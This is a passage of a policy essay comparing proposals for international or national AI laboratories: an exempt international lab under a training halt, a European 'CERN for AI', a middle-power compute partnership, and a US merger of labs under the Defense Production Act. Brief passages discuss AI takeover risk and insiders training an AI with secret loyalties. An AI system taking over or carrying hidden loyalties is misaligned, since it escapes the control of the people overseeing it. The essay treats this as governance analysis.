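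These plans assume that the lab should be exempt from the ban, and Scher and colleagues give good reasons to doubt it. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. They argue that developers can't safely learn by trial and error once an AI is capable enough to take over, because they might not be able to recover from the first serious failure. A joint lab would face both problems as much as a company would.

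Hausenloy and colleagues would reply that competition makes the danger worse because companies have reasons to prefer capable but unsafe systems. MAGIC could spend years on safer designs and stop if it couldn't prove they worked. Having no rivals is an advantage because the lab can wait, but it helps only with mistakes that come from rushing. Scher and colleagues accept that a sufficiently cautious developer might succeed by using AI to do safety research, but they consider this an irresponsible gamble because so much would be at stake.

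An exempt lab could also undermine the halt that protects it. MAGIC would look for ways to get existing abilities from smaller models. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that if these methods leaked, outsiders could apply them to the largest existing models to make them much more capable. Leaked methods would also raise *r* for everybody else. MAGIC would therefore review its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states, but it would have to keep the methods secret for as long as the halt lasted.

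One compromise is to exempt the lab from some limits but not all. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests allowing very high-risk AI only in an international joint lab, and banning AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures are possible. The two are hard to tell apart before training. A cautious version would at first limit the lab to the amount of compute that companies had used before the halt. The lab could then hire staff, test its security and study models of a familiar size, and its members could decide later whether to exceed that limit. MIRI's draft might permit this without an amendment, since its Technical Body can approve exceptions above 10^24 FLOP for activities that its director considers safe, unless the United States or China objects.

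## European plans for a CERN for AI and a middle-power partnership

A plan that begins by halting everyone else's training needs the United States to agree, and probably China too. Two other plans avoid needing this agreement by leaving existing labs alone. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a European laboratory modelled on CERN. A group of 29 researchers and policy experts has proposed that mid-sized AI powers around the world pool their computers and scientists.

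Neither plan would absorb or close any company or national programme, so governments could start without banning or buying existing labs. But the new lab would open with no frontier model or training methods of its own.

### A €30 billion laboratory

The proposed European lab would build general-purpose AI that hospitals, factories and governments could trust. In 2024, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, estimated that it would need 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, each containing two AI chips, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. They put the cost at €30 to 35 billion over three years. Their detailed estimate comes to €31.5 billion:

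| Item | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips | €13 billion | €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | A markup on the price of the chips |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and governance |

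The first three items are the data centres, which cost almost €25 billion. Juijn and colleagues would put them on one to five campuses with plenty of space and power, and would put most of the researchers in one city where people want to live. They reject the politically easier option of giving every member country a share of the machines, because the chips have to exchange data very quickly during a large training run.

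The think tank followed this with an institutional plan, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). Together the two documents suggest an order for the start-up, though neither divides it into dated phases. Once governments decide to go ahead, they would appoint the leaders, including a well-known chief scientist and a head of infrastructure probably from a big technology company. The lab would then hire programme directors. Each would have three months to refine a research plan and defend it to independent experts, and an approved programme would run for five to seven years.

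Some research could therefore begin within months of the first appointments, while the larger programmes waited for data centres. The budget covers only the first three years. Petropoulos and colleagues note that AI chips last about four years on average, so the lab would need another large sum soon after the first ran out.

Companies could fund programmes, build the data centres and sell products based on the lab's models, but would only advise on how to run the lab. The founding members would be European countries plus Canada, and their governments would control the board. Petropoulos and colleagues want the United Kingdom and Switzerland to join at the start, since both have strong AI researchers and could contribute money.

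### How quickly EuroHPC started

Petropoulos and colleagues want the lab to be a Joint Undertaking, a type of body that the European Union can create to run research with governments and companies. The EU's Council of ministers sets one up by passing a regulation, so national parliaments don't have to ratify anything. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that a treaty organisation would take too long to establish. A legal study that the think tank commissioned compared the Joint Undertaking with five other legal forms, including the treaty-based ones used for CERN and Euratom. It found that a Joint Undertaking could accept private money, develop commercial products, admit countries outside the EU and set its own salaries.

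Their example of a fast start is EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys supercomputers for Europe. They say it was operational ten months after the Commission proposed it. That's correct if "operational" means it legally existed and had begun work, but EuroHPC took much longer to gain control of its own budget and open a supercomputer.

| Date | Event | Months since the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
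| January 2018 | The European Commission proposes EuroHPC | 0 |
| November 2018 | EuroHPC begins work | 10 |
| September 2020 | EuroHPC becomes financially independent of the Commission | 32 |
| April 2021 | Its first supercomputer, Vega, opens in Slovenia | 39 |
| September 2025 | JUPITER, its first exascale machine, opens in Germany | 92 |

JUPITER, an exascale computer (one that can perform a billion billion calculations a second), came 92 months after EuroHPC was proposed. CERN's first accelerator took the same time from the first call for a European laboratory. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EuroHPC, because it didn't choose JUPITER's site until June 2022. Vega is a better measure of how long a new body takes to produce something.

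The ten months also exclude the earlier politics. In March 2017, seven governments signed a declaration promising to build a shared supercomputing network. EuroHPC began work 20 months after that declaration and opened Vega 49 months after it.

The Commission managed EuroHPC's affairs for almost two years, much as an interim secretariat would, until 2020, which DW gives as the launch date. This arrangement let EuroHPC choose its first eight host sites in June 2019 without waiting for its own finance department. A joint AI lab could borrow administrators in the same way. But if the Commission proposed the lab in January 2027 and matched EuroHPC's pace, the lab would exist by November 2027 and open its first machine in April 2030.

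Hiring was slower still. The EU's auditors, quoted by Petropoulos and colleagues, found that EuroHPC had 36 staff in 2023, well short of its recruitment target. EuroHPC blamed a shortage of administrators and the difficulty of finding rare specialists. It buys machines for other organisations to host, so it needs far fewer people than a laboratory would, but the proposed AI lab would need 3,000, many of them from a profession where companies offer millions in shares. Euratom's centre at Ispra had 960 employees about 18 months after Euratom's first group arrived, so a European body can hire quickly when its managers are willing to bend the rules.

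Petropoulos and colleagues say that EuroHPC chose its restrictive employment terms and nationality requirements, and that the AI lab should avoid both. The law may allow this, but governments would still have to approve a public body that pays its researchers several times what ministers earn.

The case against a treaty organisation is also weaker than it looks, because CERN and Intelsat both began under interim agreements that took effect within 11 weeks. Governments could do the same for AI and negotiate the permanent treaty while the lab was hiring. A Joint Undertaking would be simpler for the EU, which has created several, but would suit the other founders less well. Britain, for example, could sit on the board but would have no vote in the Council on the regulation that created the lab.

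### Pooling the middle powers' computers

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) address a wider group of countries, which they call AI bridge powers. These countries have good researchers and some computing power but can't afford to stay at the frontier alone. The 29 contributors, who include the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, work mainly in Europe and Canada, with others from South Korea and India.

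They argue that such countries must choose between dependency and weakness. If these countries adopt American or Chinese AI, the suppliers could raise prices, take data or cut off access. If they limit its use, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. Almost none of them could afford to build a national alternative, but together they could share the fixed cost of training a model.

The partnership would begin with machines that already exist or will soon. JUPITER has 24,000 AI chips, and France is building a second exascale machine, Alice Recoque. The partnership could also rent compute at first, but Abecassis and colleagues warn that a foreign owner could cut off its access or tamper with its models. They want the partnership to move gradually to machines its members own.

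All this is small by American standards. According to Abecassis and colleagues, in October 2025 the United States had computing capacity of 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. Even if those six pooled everything, the United States would have almost 14 times as much.

Abecassis and colleagues suggest linking data centres in different countries for some of the early training, and cite work by French and British institutions on training across separate sites. But Juijn and colleagues say that spreading chips this widely would make large training runs unacceptably inefficient. Data centres in different countries can still easily run separate experiments, prepare data or serve finished models to users, so the partnership should probably use one large site for its main training run and the rest for these tasks.

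The partnership would find staff by inviting researchers home. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning either came from a country other than the United States and China or worked in one. The count includes people who left Europe or Canada decades ago and now work in California, so it measures connections to these countries and is weak evidence of how many people would move. Citations also favour senior academics over the younger engineers who run large training jobs.

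Abecassis and colleagues propose offering researchers high salaries, frontier-scale compute and a project with a public purpose. This might appeal to those who dislike how AI companies behave. It would help if the compute were available before they had to resign.

Members would also share the cost of expert-labelled data. Their AI companies could stop trying to train the largest models and adapt the partnership's instead. No company would have to do this, but one that still wanted to build frontier models might have to compete with a lab partly funded by its own taxes.

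Abecassis and colleagues leave most of the start-up unscheduled. They say governments need to act rapidly, but set no date for a decision, a first training run or an end to renting. They don't choose a legal form, name the founding members or divide up the costs, and they propose no interim body to make these decisions. They say they want to avoid pre-empting the founders, which is reasonable for a short memo, but the site contest that delayed ITER arose from this kind of open question.

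### The gigafactories are late

The plan's main source of new compute is the EU's programme of AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres. Abecassis and colleagues expected five by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips. As of early December 2026, the EU hasn't chosen who will build any of them.

The 2027 date was already optimistic when the paper was written. In mid-2025, BeBeez reported that the Commission wanted three to five sites of about 100,000 chips each, would choose the locations later that year and hoped to begin operations in 2028. The Commission did not choose any sites in 2025. The EU passed the necessary law at the start of 2026 and invited bids on 30 July.

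The programme now covers up to seven sites. The Commission wanted them operating by mid-2028, according to *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (Euronews, 2026). *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) gives the same date for the first sites and notes that the plan has been delayed repeatedly.

The gigafactory schedule has since slipped again. Bids were due on 12 November 2026, and eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* put the selection of winners in early 2027 and working sites within 18 months of signing contracts. On 5 November the organisers extended the deadline. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists two closing dates, 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. The later date is 12 weeks after the November deadline. If the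 rest of the schedule moves by the same amount, the first sites will open around autumn 2028.

They also won't start at full size. The call has two phases, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. In the first, each medium-sized site must install at least as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI factory has today, which is about 25,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Abecassis and colleagues assumed. (AI factories are the EU's existing, smaller AI centres, attached to public supercomputers.) The operators then have up to a year to expand. The larger sites may reach 100,000 chips, but probably not before 2029.

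A joint lab could use only part of this capacity. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that private consortia will finance and run the sites, while public bodies promise in advance to buy computing time. The EU can spend up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment on these purchases, and national governments must at least match what it spends. If each spends 17% and receives a proportional amount of time, public bodies will control about a third of each site's computing time. At a site with 25,000 chips, that would be equivalent to about 8,500 chips, which a joint lab would have to share with universities and other public users.

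Private customers will take the rest, and they may include the American cloud companies on which the programme is meant to reduce Europe's dependence. Open Future points out that bidders can use these companies as anchor customers, especially in the first phase. The chips will also be mostly American.

The public money is also uncertain. The headline figure is €30 billion, of which DW says €10 billion would be public. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget, but another €4 billion depends on the budget that starts in 2028, which governments haven't yet agreed on. According to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026), most of the public funding will come from that later budget.

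The Commission estimates that the gigafactories and the 19 AI factories would together more than double the EU's current AI computing capacity (Quartz, 2026). But the first gigafactory should open about 43 months after the Commission announced the programme in February 2025, close to the 39 months EuroHPC needed for Vega. Some private companies have built much larger data centres in far less time.

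### What became of the Commission's promise

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised in 2024 to create a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. In February 2025 she told a summit in Paris that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The Commission then divided the promise between two programmes. The gigafactories would supply computing power, and the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) would support research.

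The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the €30 billion plan, tried to reunite the two in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*. It suggested making RAISE an independent laboratory that has its own researchers and is the largest user of the gigafactories' public share. The researchers could start on the smaller AI factories and rented cloud computers, then move their best ideas to the gigafactories once those were built. This is the most practical start-up sequence in any of these European proposals, because it lets hiring and construction happen at the same time.

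The Commission chose a more modest plan, launching a pilot of RAISE in November 2025 as a virtual institute with €107 million from the EU's research budget. That is about a third of one per cent of what Juijn and colleagues thought a competitive lab would cost. The money supports scientists at existing institutions and isn't meant to pay for a laboratory that trains frontier models.

Hoos and Irgens, who lead a European association of AI laboratories, accuse the Commission of playing with words. They say CERN succeeded because it had stable public funding under a treaty, was independent of companies and the Commission, and brought scientists together in one place. The gigafactories are scattered and mostly private, and RAISE is largely a set of grants. Hoos is also one of the 29 contributors to the middle-power plan.

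Hoos and Irgens would therefore choose the treaty organisation that Petropoulos and colleagues reject. Their strongest point is that a Joint Undertaking can start quickly but depends on EU budgets, which governments renegotiate every seven years. The gigafactories show how awkward that can be when a project spans two budgets. An interim agreement followed by a treaty could provide both speed and stability.

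Hoos and Irgens want willing governments to create the lab themselves. Seven governments have now backed the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), which is closer to a CERN for AI than anything the Commission has built. But its initial funding is about a thirtieth of the sum in the 2024 proposal, and much of its money comes from private donors or investors. CERN's founders avoided private funding.

### Reaching the frontier from behind

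A new lab could probably get enough compute for one large training run by using all of the JUPITER supercomputer, whose chips are each roughly equivalent to an H100. At the optimistic speeds in MIRI's draft agreement, JUPITER could perform 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less than that. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, the run would take about four months. Governments would have to move JUPITER's other users elsewhere, but they wouldn't need a new building.

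This supports the claim by Abecassis and colleagues that pooled public machines could produce a model near the current frontier. Staying near the frontier would be harder. They acknowledge that a frontier programme needs repeated training runs, many experiments and quick recovery from failures. They also expect the cost of the leading compute cluster to rise from $3 billion in 2025 to about $21 billion in 2028, though they regard these projections as unreliable, and some other forecasts are much higher.

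Money and chips may not be enough either. Abecassis and colleagues observe that Meta had plenty of both but still struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it had too few leading researchers. A public lab would have less money than Meta and would recruit from the same small group of people. The more hopeful examples they give are DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the leading models while spending less. DeepSeek is weaker evidence than it seems because, according to the Centre for Future Generations, it still needed computing infrastructure worth billions.

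The lab could save time by starting from an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for others to use. Juijn and colleagues recommend this if open models stay competitive. The lab would have a capable system on its first day, and its researchers could concentrate on improving it. But the lab would still lack the methods used to train the model, and the next version might not be open. Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to press companies to keep the most dangerous models closed.

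Both groups also answer that the lab doesn't have to lead. Juijn and colleagues want it to pursue three to ten neglected approaches, such as systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour, rather than try to beat American companies with the methods those companies know best. If one approach worked, the lab could overtake the companies without matching their spending. Petropoulos and colleagues accept that most would probably fail. They want the lab to be able to advance the frontier one day, but don't expect it to do so when it opens.

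Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership "need not dominate the frontier to exert meaningful influence". A model somewhat behind the best would still give members a supply of AI that nobody could cut off, and some bargaining power over AI rules. Even a failed attempt would leave them with data centres, trained staff and useful datasets.

This is a good argument for a project whose aim is independence. A country that loses access to American AI would much rather have a model that is a year old than none. The argument is less convincing for a commercial project, because Juijn and colleagues themselves describe AI as a market where the winner takes most customers and inferior models may attract hardly any.

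The answer is also hard to reconcile with another part of the middle-power plan. Abecassis and colleagues reject "fast-following", which means copying the leaders a few months later, because the leaders' advantage could grow quickly once AI systems can do AI research. But a partnership that began in 2027 or 2028 would itself be following the leaders for at least its first few years. If AI does speed up research that much, the gap could widen faster than the partnership could close it. If progress is slower, the partnership has a reasonable chance of catching up, but its members have less reason to hurry.

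A trailing lab would have little direct control over the most dangerous systems, which other organisations would be building. It could still develop safety methods that the leaders chose to adopt, and Abecassis and colleagues hope that its example would encourage companies to compete on responsibility. MAGIC's designers would worry that a well-funded public lab trying to catch up would instead add to the competition they consider dangerous, unless its members were willing to let it stay behind.

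## Merging American labs by government order

The United States could merge American AI companies under its own law, without waiting for a treaty, and let allies join later. If the government could secure the companies' frontier models, working data centres and the people who built them, the project would start with all three. A new European lab would spend its first years catching up with those companies.

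### The Commission's recommendation and what followed

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended something that sounded like a government-ordered merger of American labs. The first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

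The proposal was milder than its name suggests. The Commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority levels, so that suppliers would fill those defence orders before other work. Neither measure would merge any labs, and the recommendation made no provision for allies.

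Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had gone further that summer in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that around 2026 or 2027 officials would start asking whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project, and would decide they did. By mid-2025 the US Department of Energy was repeatedly comparing AI to the Manhattan Project, as Berg and Ho noted in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025).

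The department announced a set of partnerships. Companies help pay for new supercomputers at the national laboratories in exchange for computing time, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. One of the supercomputers, Equinox, has 10,000 AI chips, a tenth of what the EU hopes to put in a single large gigafactory. Others were due in 2027 and 2028. As of early December 2026, the government has not publicly merged any frontier labs or announced a plan to do so.

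### What the government could order

The law people usually have in mind is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein distinguishes several powers in the act's main section. The government can move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue, and routinely does. It can also make a company accept a contract, and it can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary for national defence.

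The allocation power sounds almost unlimited, but presidents have barely used it since the Korean War, when officials rationed metals such as copper and aluminium. Nobody knows how broadly courts would let a president use it. By default, companies can also refuse a priority order for something they don't supply.

| Tool | What it could bring into a project | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | New chips, cloud computing time and access to existing models | It speeds up delivery of things a company already sells |
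| Compelled contract | The same, and possibly new training work | The law doesn't clearly cover new products |
| Allocation | Compute that competitors would otherwise use | Largely untested in court |
| Taking with compensation | Buildings, chips and perhaps weights and code | Probably needs a new law and a very large sum |
| Licence to train | Nothing directly, but a lab might share compute or accept inspectors to get one | Needs a new law |

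The government could use allocation to close a lab without anyone buying it. If the president assigned nearly all suitable chips to one project, other companies would have almost none left for training. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, calls this a possible "de-facto ban" on outside training runs. A literal reading of the act seems to allow it, but Hastings-Woodhouse says experts dispute whether it would work, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

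Taking ownership of the labs would be harder. The original Defense Production Act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president would probably need a new law to take over a lab today, and the Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation.

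Anthropic alone was valued at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). The owners and the government would also argue about the date of the valuation, because a ban on training would greatly reduce a lab's value. A government that banned training before buying the labs could save a great deal of money, but it would probably face years of lawsuits over it.

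Licensing would leave the labs in private hands. Congress could require a licence for training above a compute threshold and attach conditions, such as government security or a share of computing time for the joint project. The nearest American precedent, President Biden's 2023 executive order, was much weaker. It used a different part of the DPA to make companies report on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but they didn't need permission, and the government revoked the order in January 2025.

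None of these tools can make researchers do good work. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, so the staff of a merged lab could resign, and much of what they know about training models isn't written down. A government that took over all of a lab's chips and files could still struggle to train the next model if the people who trained the last one had left.

The DPA also expires unless Congress renews it every few years, and it lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new contracts with priority ratings, although the law firm Haynes Boone thinks they can arguably still place orders under some existing ones. The latest extension ran until 30 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would add five years. In October 2026, the administration announced that it would use the act again, this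 time to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). That suggests at least the act's funding powers were still in force after 30 September.

Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises presidents of both parties for stretching the meaning of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. A definition broad enough to cover petrol would surely cover frontier AI. It is harder to say which orders the president could legally give an AI company.

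### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government came close to testing this in February 2026. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had accepted those terms, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that within 180 days all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use."

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to agree. According to Fortune (2026), he threatened either to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would force military contractors to cut ties with it, or to invoke the DPA.

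Rozenshtein thought the outcome in court would depend on what Hegseth demanded. If Hegseth wanted the same model without the contractual restrictions, the government could say it was buying an existing product on new terms. Anthropic could answer that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, so this would be a new product. Rozenshtein thought the broad wording on allocation slightly favoured the government.

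Retraining Claude to remove its safeguards would look much more like making a new product. The FBI similarly tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and in one such case a judge refused to order it. The government would have a stronger legal basis under the Defense Production Act than it had against Apple. But forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech, if courts regard decisions about a model's values as editorial choices.

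According to jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the dispute ended when the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government threatened to use the DPA but did not invoke it. This is little evidence of whether an order would have survived in court, but it shows that the Pentagon chose the designation when it had both options. The designation would not help with a merger, because driving customers away from a lab does not bring its chips or staff into a project.

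A merger would also require much more than Hegseth asked for. By Rozenshtein's reasoning, an order for computing time should be fairly safe legally, because cloud companies sell it every day. An order to hand over model weights would be doubtful, because companies that sell access to a model normally keep the weights. Ordering two competitors to build a new model together would be even closer to forced retraining.

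Because refusal carries criminal penalties, companies that fought such an order would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. Judges can grant one within days. The merger could then be left half-finished while the labs' foreign competitors kept working.

A president who forced a merger under the DPA might also have trouble getting Congress to renew the act. The Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using it against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports.

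Still, threats can work without a court victory. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the deadline. A government that wanted to merge labs might use the DPA mainly to pressure them to negotiate.

### The merger in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of an American merger is fictional. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes how superhuman AI might arrive, with two alternative endings, and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises. In the "slowdown" ending, the president consolidates American AI around a leading company called OpenBrain, which competes with China's DeepCent.

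| Date in the scenario | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China starts to merge its AI companies, which takes about a year |
| May 2027 | OpenBrain's Pentagon contract gives its model developers two months to get security clearances |
| August 2027 | The White House drafts a plan to give OpenBrain its competitors' data centres |
| October 2027 | A joint committee of company leaders and officials takes charge of OpenBrain and votes 6–4 to slow down |
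| November 2027 | The president uses the DPA to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain |
| December 2027 | American and Chinese diplomats consider an international project, and nothing comes of it |
| April 2028 | OpenBrain has superintelligence |

The merger raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. DeepCent has 10%, so OpenBrain goes from having twice as much compute as DeepCent to five times as much. All American companies together had about 70% in August, so roughly 20% stays outside the project. The committee then grows to include five to ten technology executives, some from the former competitors, and five to ten government officials.

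Three months pass between the contingency plan and the order. It's hard to treat this as an estimate for a real merger, because the scenario removes most causes of delay. The other companies' leaders agree to support the takeover in return for concessions, including a place in the project, so the merger is partly voluntary. AI systems already do nearly all the research, and OpenBrain started months ahead of its competitors, so it needs their chips but has little use for their models or most of their staff.

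If the leading labs were about equally advanced, the government would have to choose one lab's methods and persuade everyone else to learn them. Employees could also object. In the AI 2027 scenario, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea after intense protests by the staff.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they don't endorse many of the choices in this ending. They have also lengthened their forecasts since publication. In July 2026 they instead recommended a verified slowdown in which several companies in several countries would develop AI over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

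### How large a pooled project could be

Berg and Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated how much compute an American project could gather. They assumed that the government would pool private companies' compute and spend as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. Apollo's share, 0.8%, would be about $244 billion a year.

In their first calculation, that sum is spent in each of three years, and 80% of it goes to hardware. They assume that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year and that the chips run for 100 days at 40% of their top speed. Using a less precise number format doubles the speed. The result is a training run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

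The second calculation extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers and pools nearly all the chips those customers would own. That gives 27 million H100-equivalents and a training run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Berg and Ho settled on an estimate of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the largest training run known when they wrote, and would come roughly two years earlier than the existing trend implies.

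Running all the chips in one place would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought electricity wouldn't be the main bottleneck, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. They also suggested that the government could use the DPA to requisition electricity from nearby plants. But the DPA's requisition authority expired in 1953, so the government would have to rely on the act's untested allocation authority.

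This was not meant as a forecast. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and a sudden surge in demand would raise prices. A lab also can't make its training runs hundreds of times larger in one step. It has to run smaller tests first, and these take time however many chips it owns.

The 2027 date now looks less plausible because no national project has begun. A 100-day training run would have to start by 22 September to finish by the end of that year, which leaves less than ten months to merge the labs, connect the chips and secure the power. The estimate of total compute may prove more accurate, since the second calculation depends on companies continuing to buy chips rather than on new government money.

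A training run of this size also looks less necessary than it did. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, under a quarter of the largest run in Berg and Ho's comparison. A cluster that could do 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days could do 10^26 in about 72 minutes. A pooled project would probably use most of its chips for experiments and running AIs that do research, which don't require all the chips to be in one place.

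Pooling has a smaller benefit without the extra spending. Berg and Ho estimate that it would give the project 4 to 5 times the compute of the largest single company, which is worth about a year. If pooling multiplies compute by *m*, and the largest company's compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time gained is

*t* = log(*m*) / log(*g*).

With *m* at 4.5 and *g* at 4, the gain is 13 months. If the project could use only 60% of the pooled chips together, because the rest were the wrong type or served other customers, *m* would fall to 2.7 and the gain to under nine months. If the merger also disrupted research for six months, less than three months would be left. The case for pooling to go faster therefore depends heavily on how smoothly the labs can combine.

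### Joining the labs together

The first difficulty is that American labs train on different chips, designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Google's chips, called TPUs, made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024, by Berg and Ho's figure. Software written for one type of chip needs substantial changes to run well on another, so engineers usually keep a large training run on a single type. The project could still use mixed chips for separate experiments.

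Each lab also has its own tools for preparing data, scheduling jobs and testing models, and someone would have to decide which to keep. Five merged labs would bring five teams for every stage of training, and the teams whose tools were dropped would have to learn a competitor's system or leave. Some duplication is useful, because different labs try different ideas, and a project that merged all its teams in the first month would lose that variety.

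Security would slow things further. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. If that's even partly true, a merger would give each lab's spies access to the other labs' secrets. Suppose each of five labs independently had a 30% chance of containing a spy. The merged project would then have an 83% chance of containing at least one, before anyone new joined. Checking people before sharing anything would be safer, but the researchers would have to wait.

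In *AI 2027*, most OpenBrain staff get security clearances within two months, but the company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and employees who worry about safety. Losing them does OpenBrain little harm because AI is doing most of the work. A project that still depended on its researchers would suffer much more, and it might lose the people most likely to notice a dangerous mistake.

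Labs use the same data centres for research and for serving the public. If a company used 40% of its chips for customers and the government took 80% of the total, the remaining 20% would meet only half of its customers' needs. Hospitals, banks and government offices would ask for exemptions. The project could take the research chips first, but companies move chips between research and customer use as demand changes during the day.

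Congress may restrict such orders. An amendment before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would stop the government from using the DPA to control the civilian market for any material for more than a year. The president could extend that limit by at most 180 days. An allocation of chips might therefore end before a long research programme did.

A government in a hurry would probably do best to choose one lab as the contractor, leave its software and management mostly alone, and give it other companies' chips in stages. The government could invite researchers from the other labs to join and merge the remaining teams later. This would be unfair to the other labs and give one company enormous influence over the project, but it would avoid rebuilding everything at once.

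### One project or several

A merger might be a mistake even if it worked. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

One argument for merging the labs is that a single project, with no other Western lab about to overtake it, could spend longer on safety. Fewer labs would also mean fewer chances for someone to build an AI that people can't control. Forethought replies that regulation could reduce competitive pressure, and that teams inside one project can race each other. It adds that competition sometimes helps safety, because companies publish safety research to look responsible and have reasons to expose each other's failures.

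A merger could increase or reduce the American lead over China. Pooling compute might increase it and give the United States time to pause when AI became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own labs, and could do so more effectively. A merged American project might also become bureaucratic and less inventive, or provoke China into blockading Taiwan. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, slowing down later would be politically awkward.

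Security is the best argument for a single project. The government would have fewer systems to protect and more money for each. Forethought accepts that the weights would be harder to steal. But a single project would also be a more tempting target, and the government could instead impose strict security on several companies.

Forethought's conclusion rests mainly on the risk of concentrated power. A single project would have no competitor to sell the public a similar model or reveal misconduct, and it would be close to the president. It would be easier for insiders to train an AI with secret loyalties, or for a small group to stage a coup. Legal safeguards might help at first, but a project with enough power could ignore them.

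Hastings-Woodhouse proposes one of the firmer safeguards, a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block new training runs. Such a board would be better than an advisory committee, but it would work only if the president and the project obeyed it, which Forethought doubts.

The Anthropic dispute supports Forethought's worry. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a separate company. In a merged project, the government would have been both customer and owner, so it would not have needed threats to get its terms. But the competitors that accepted the terms made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Anthropic, so having several labs protects a safeguard only if enough of them insist on it.

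The case for a single project depends much on how likely AI itself is to take over. Forethought puts that risk below 10%, a lower estimate than that of many people who worry about it, and so gives more weight to human abuses of power. Someone who put the risk at 50% could accept all of Forethought's arguments and still want a single project if it were the only way to slow AI development.

Forethought also argues that a merger is not inevitable. Training costs may push small labs out, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to build, a second project could split the revenue and still cover its costs. To stop the leading lab from pulling too far ahead, the government could make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

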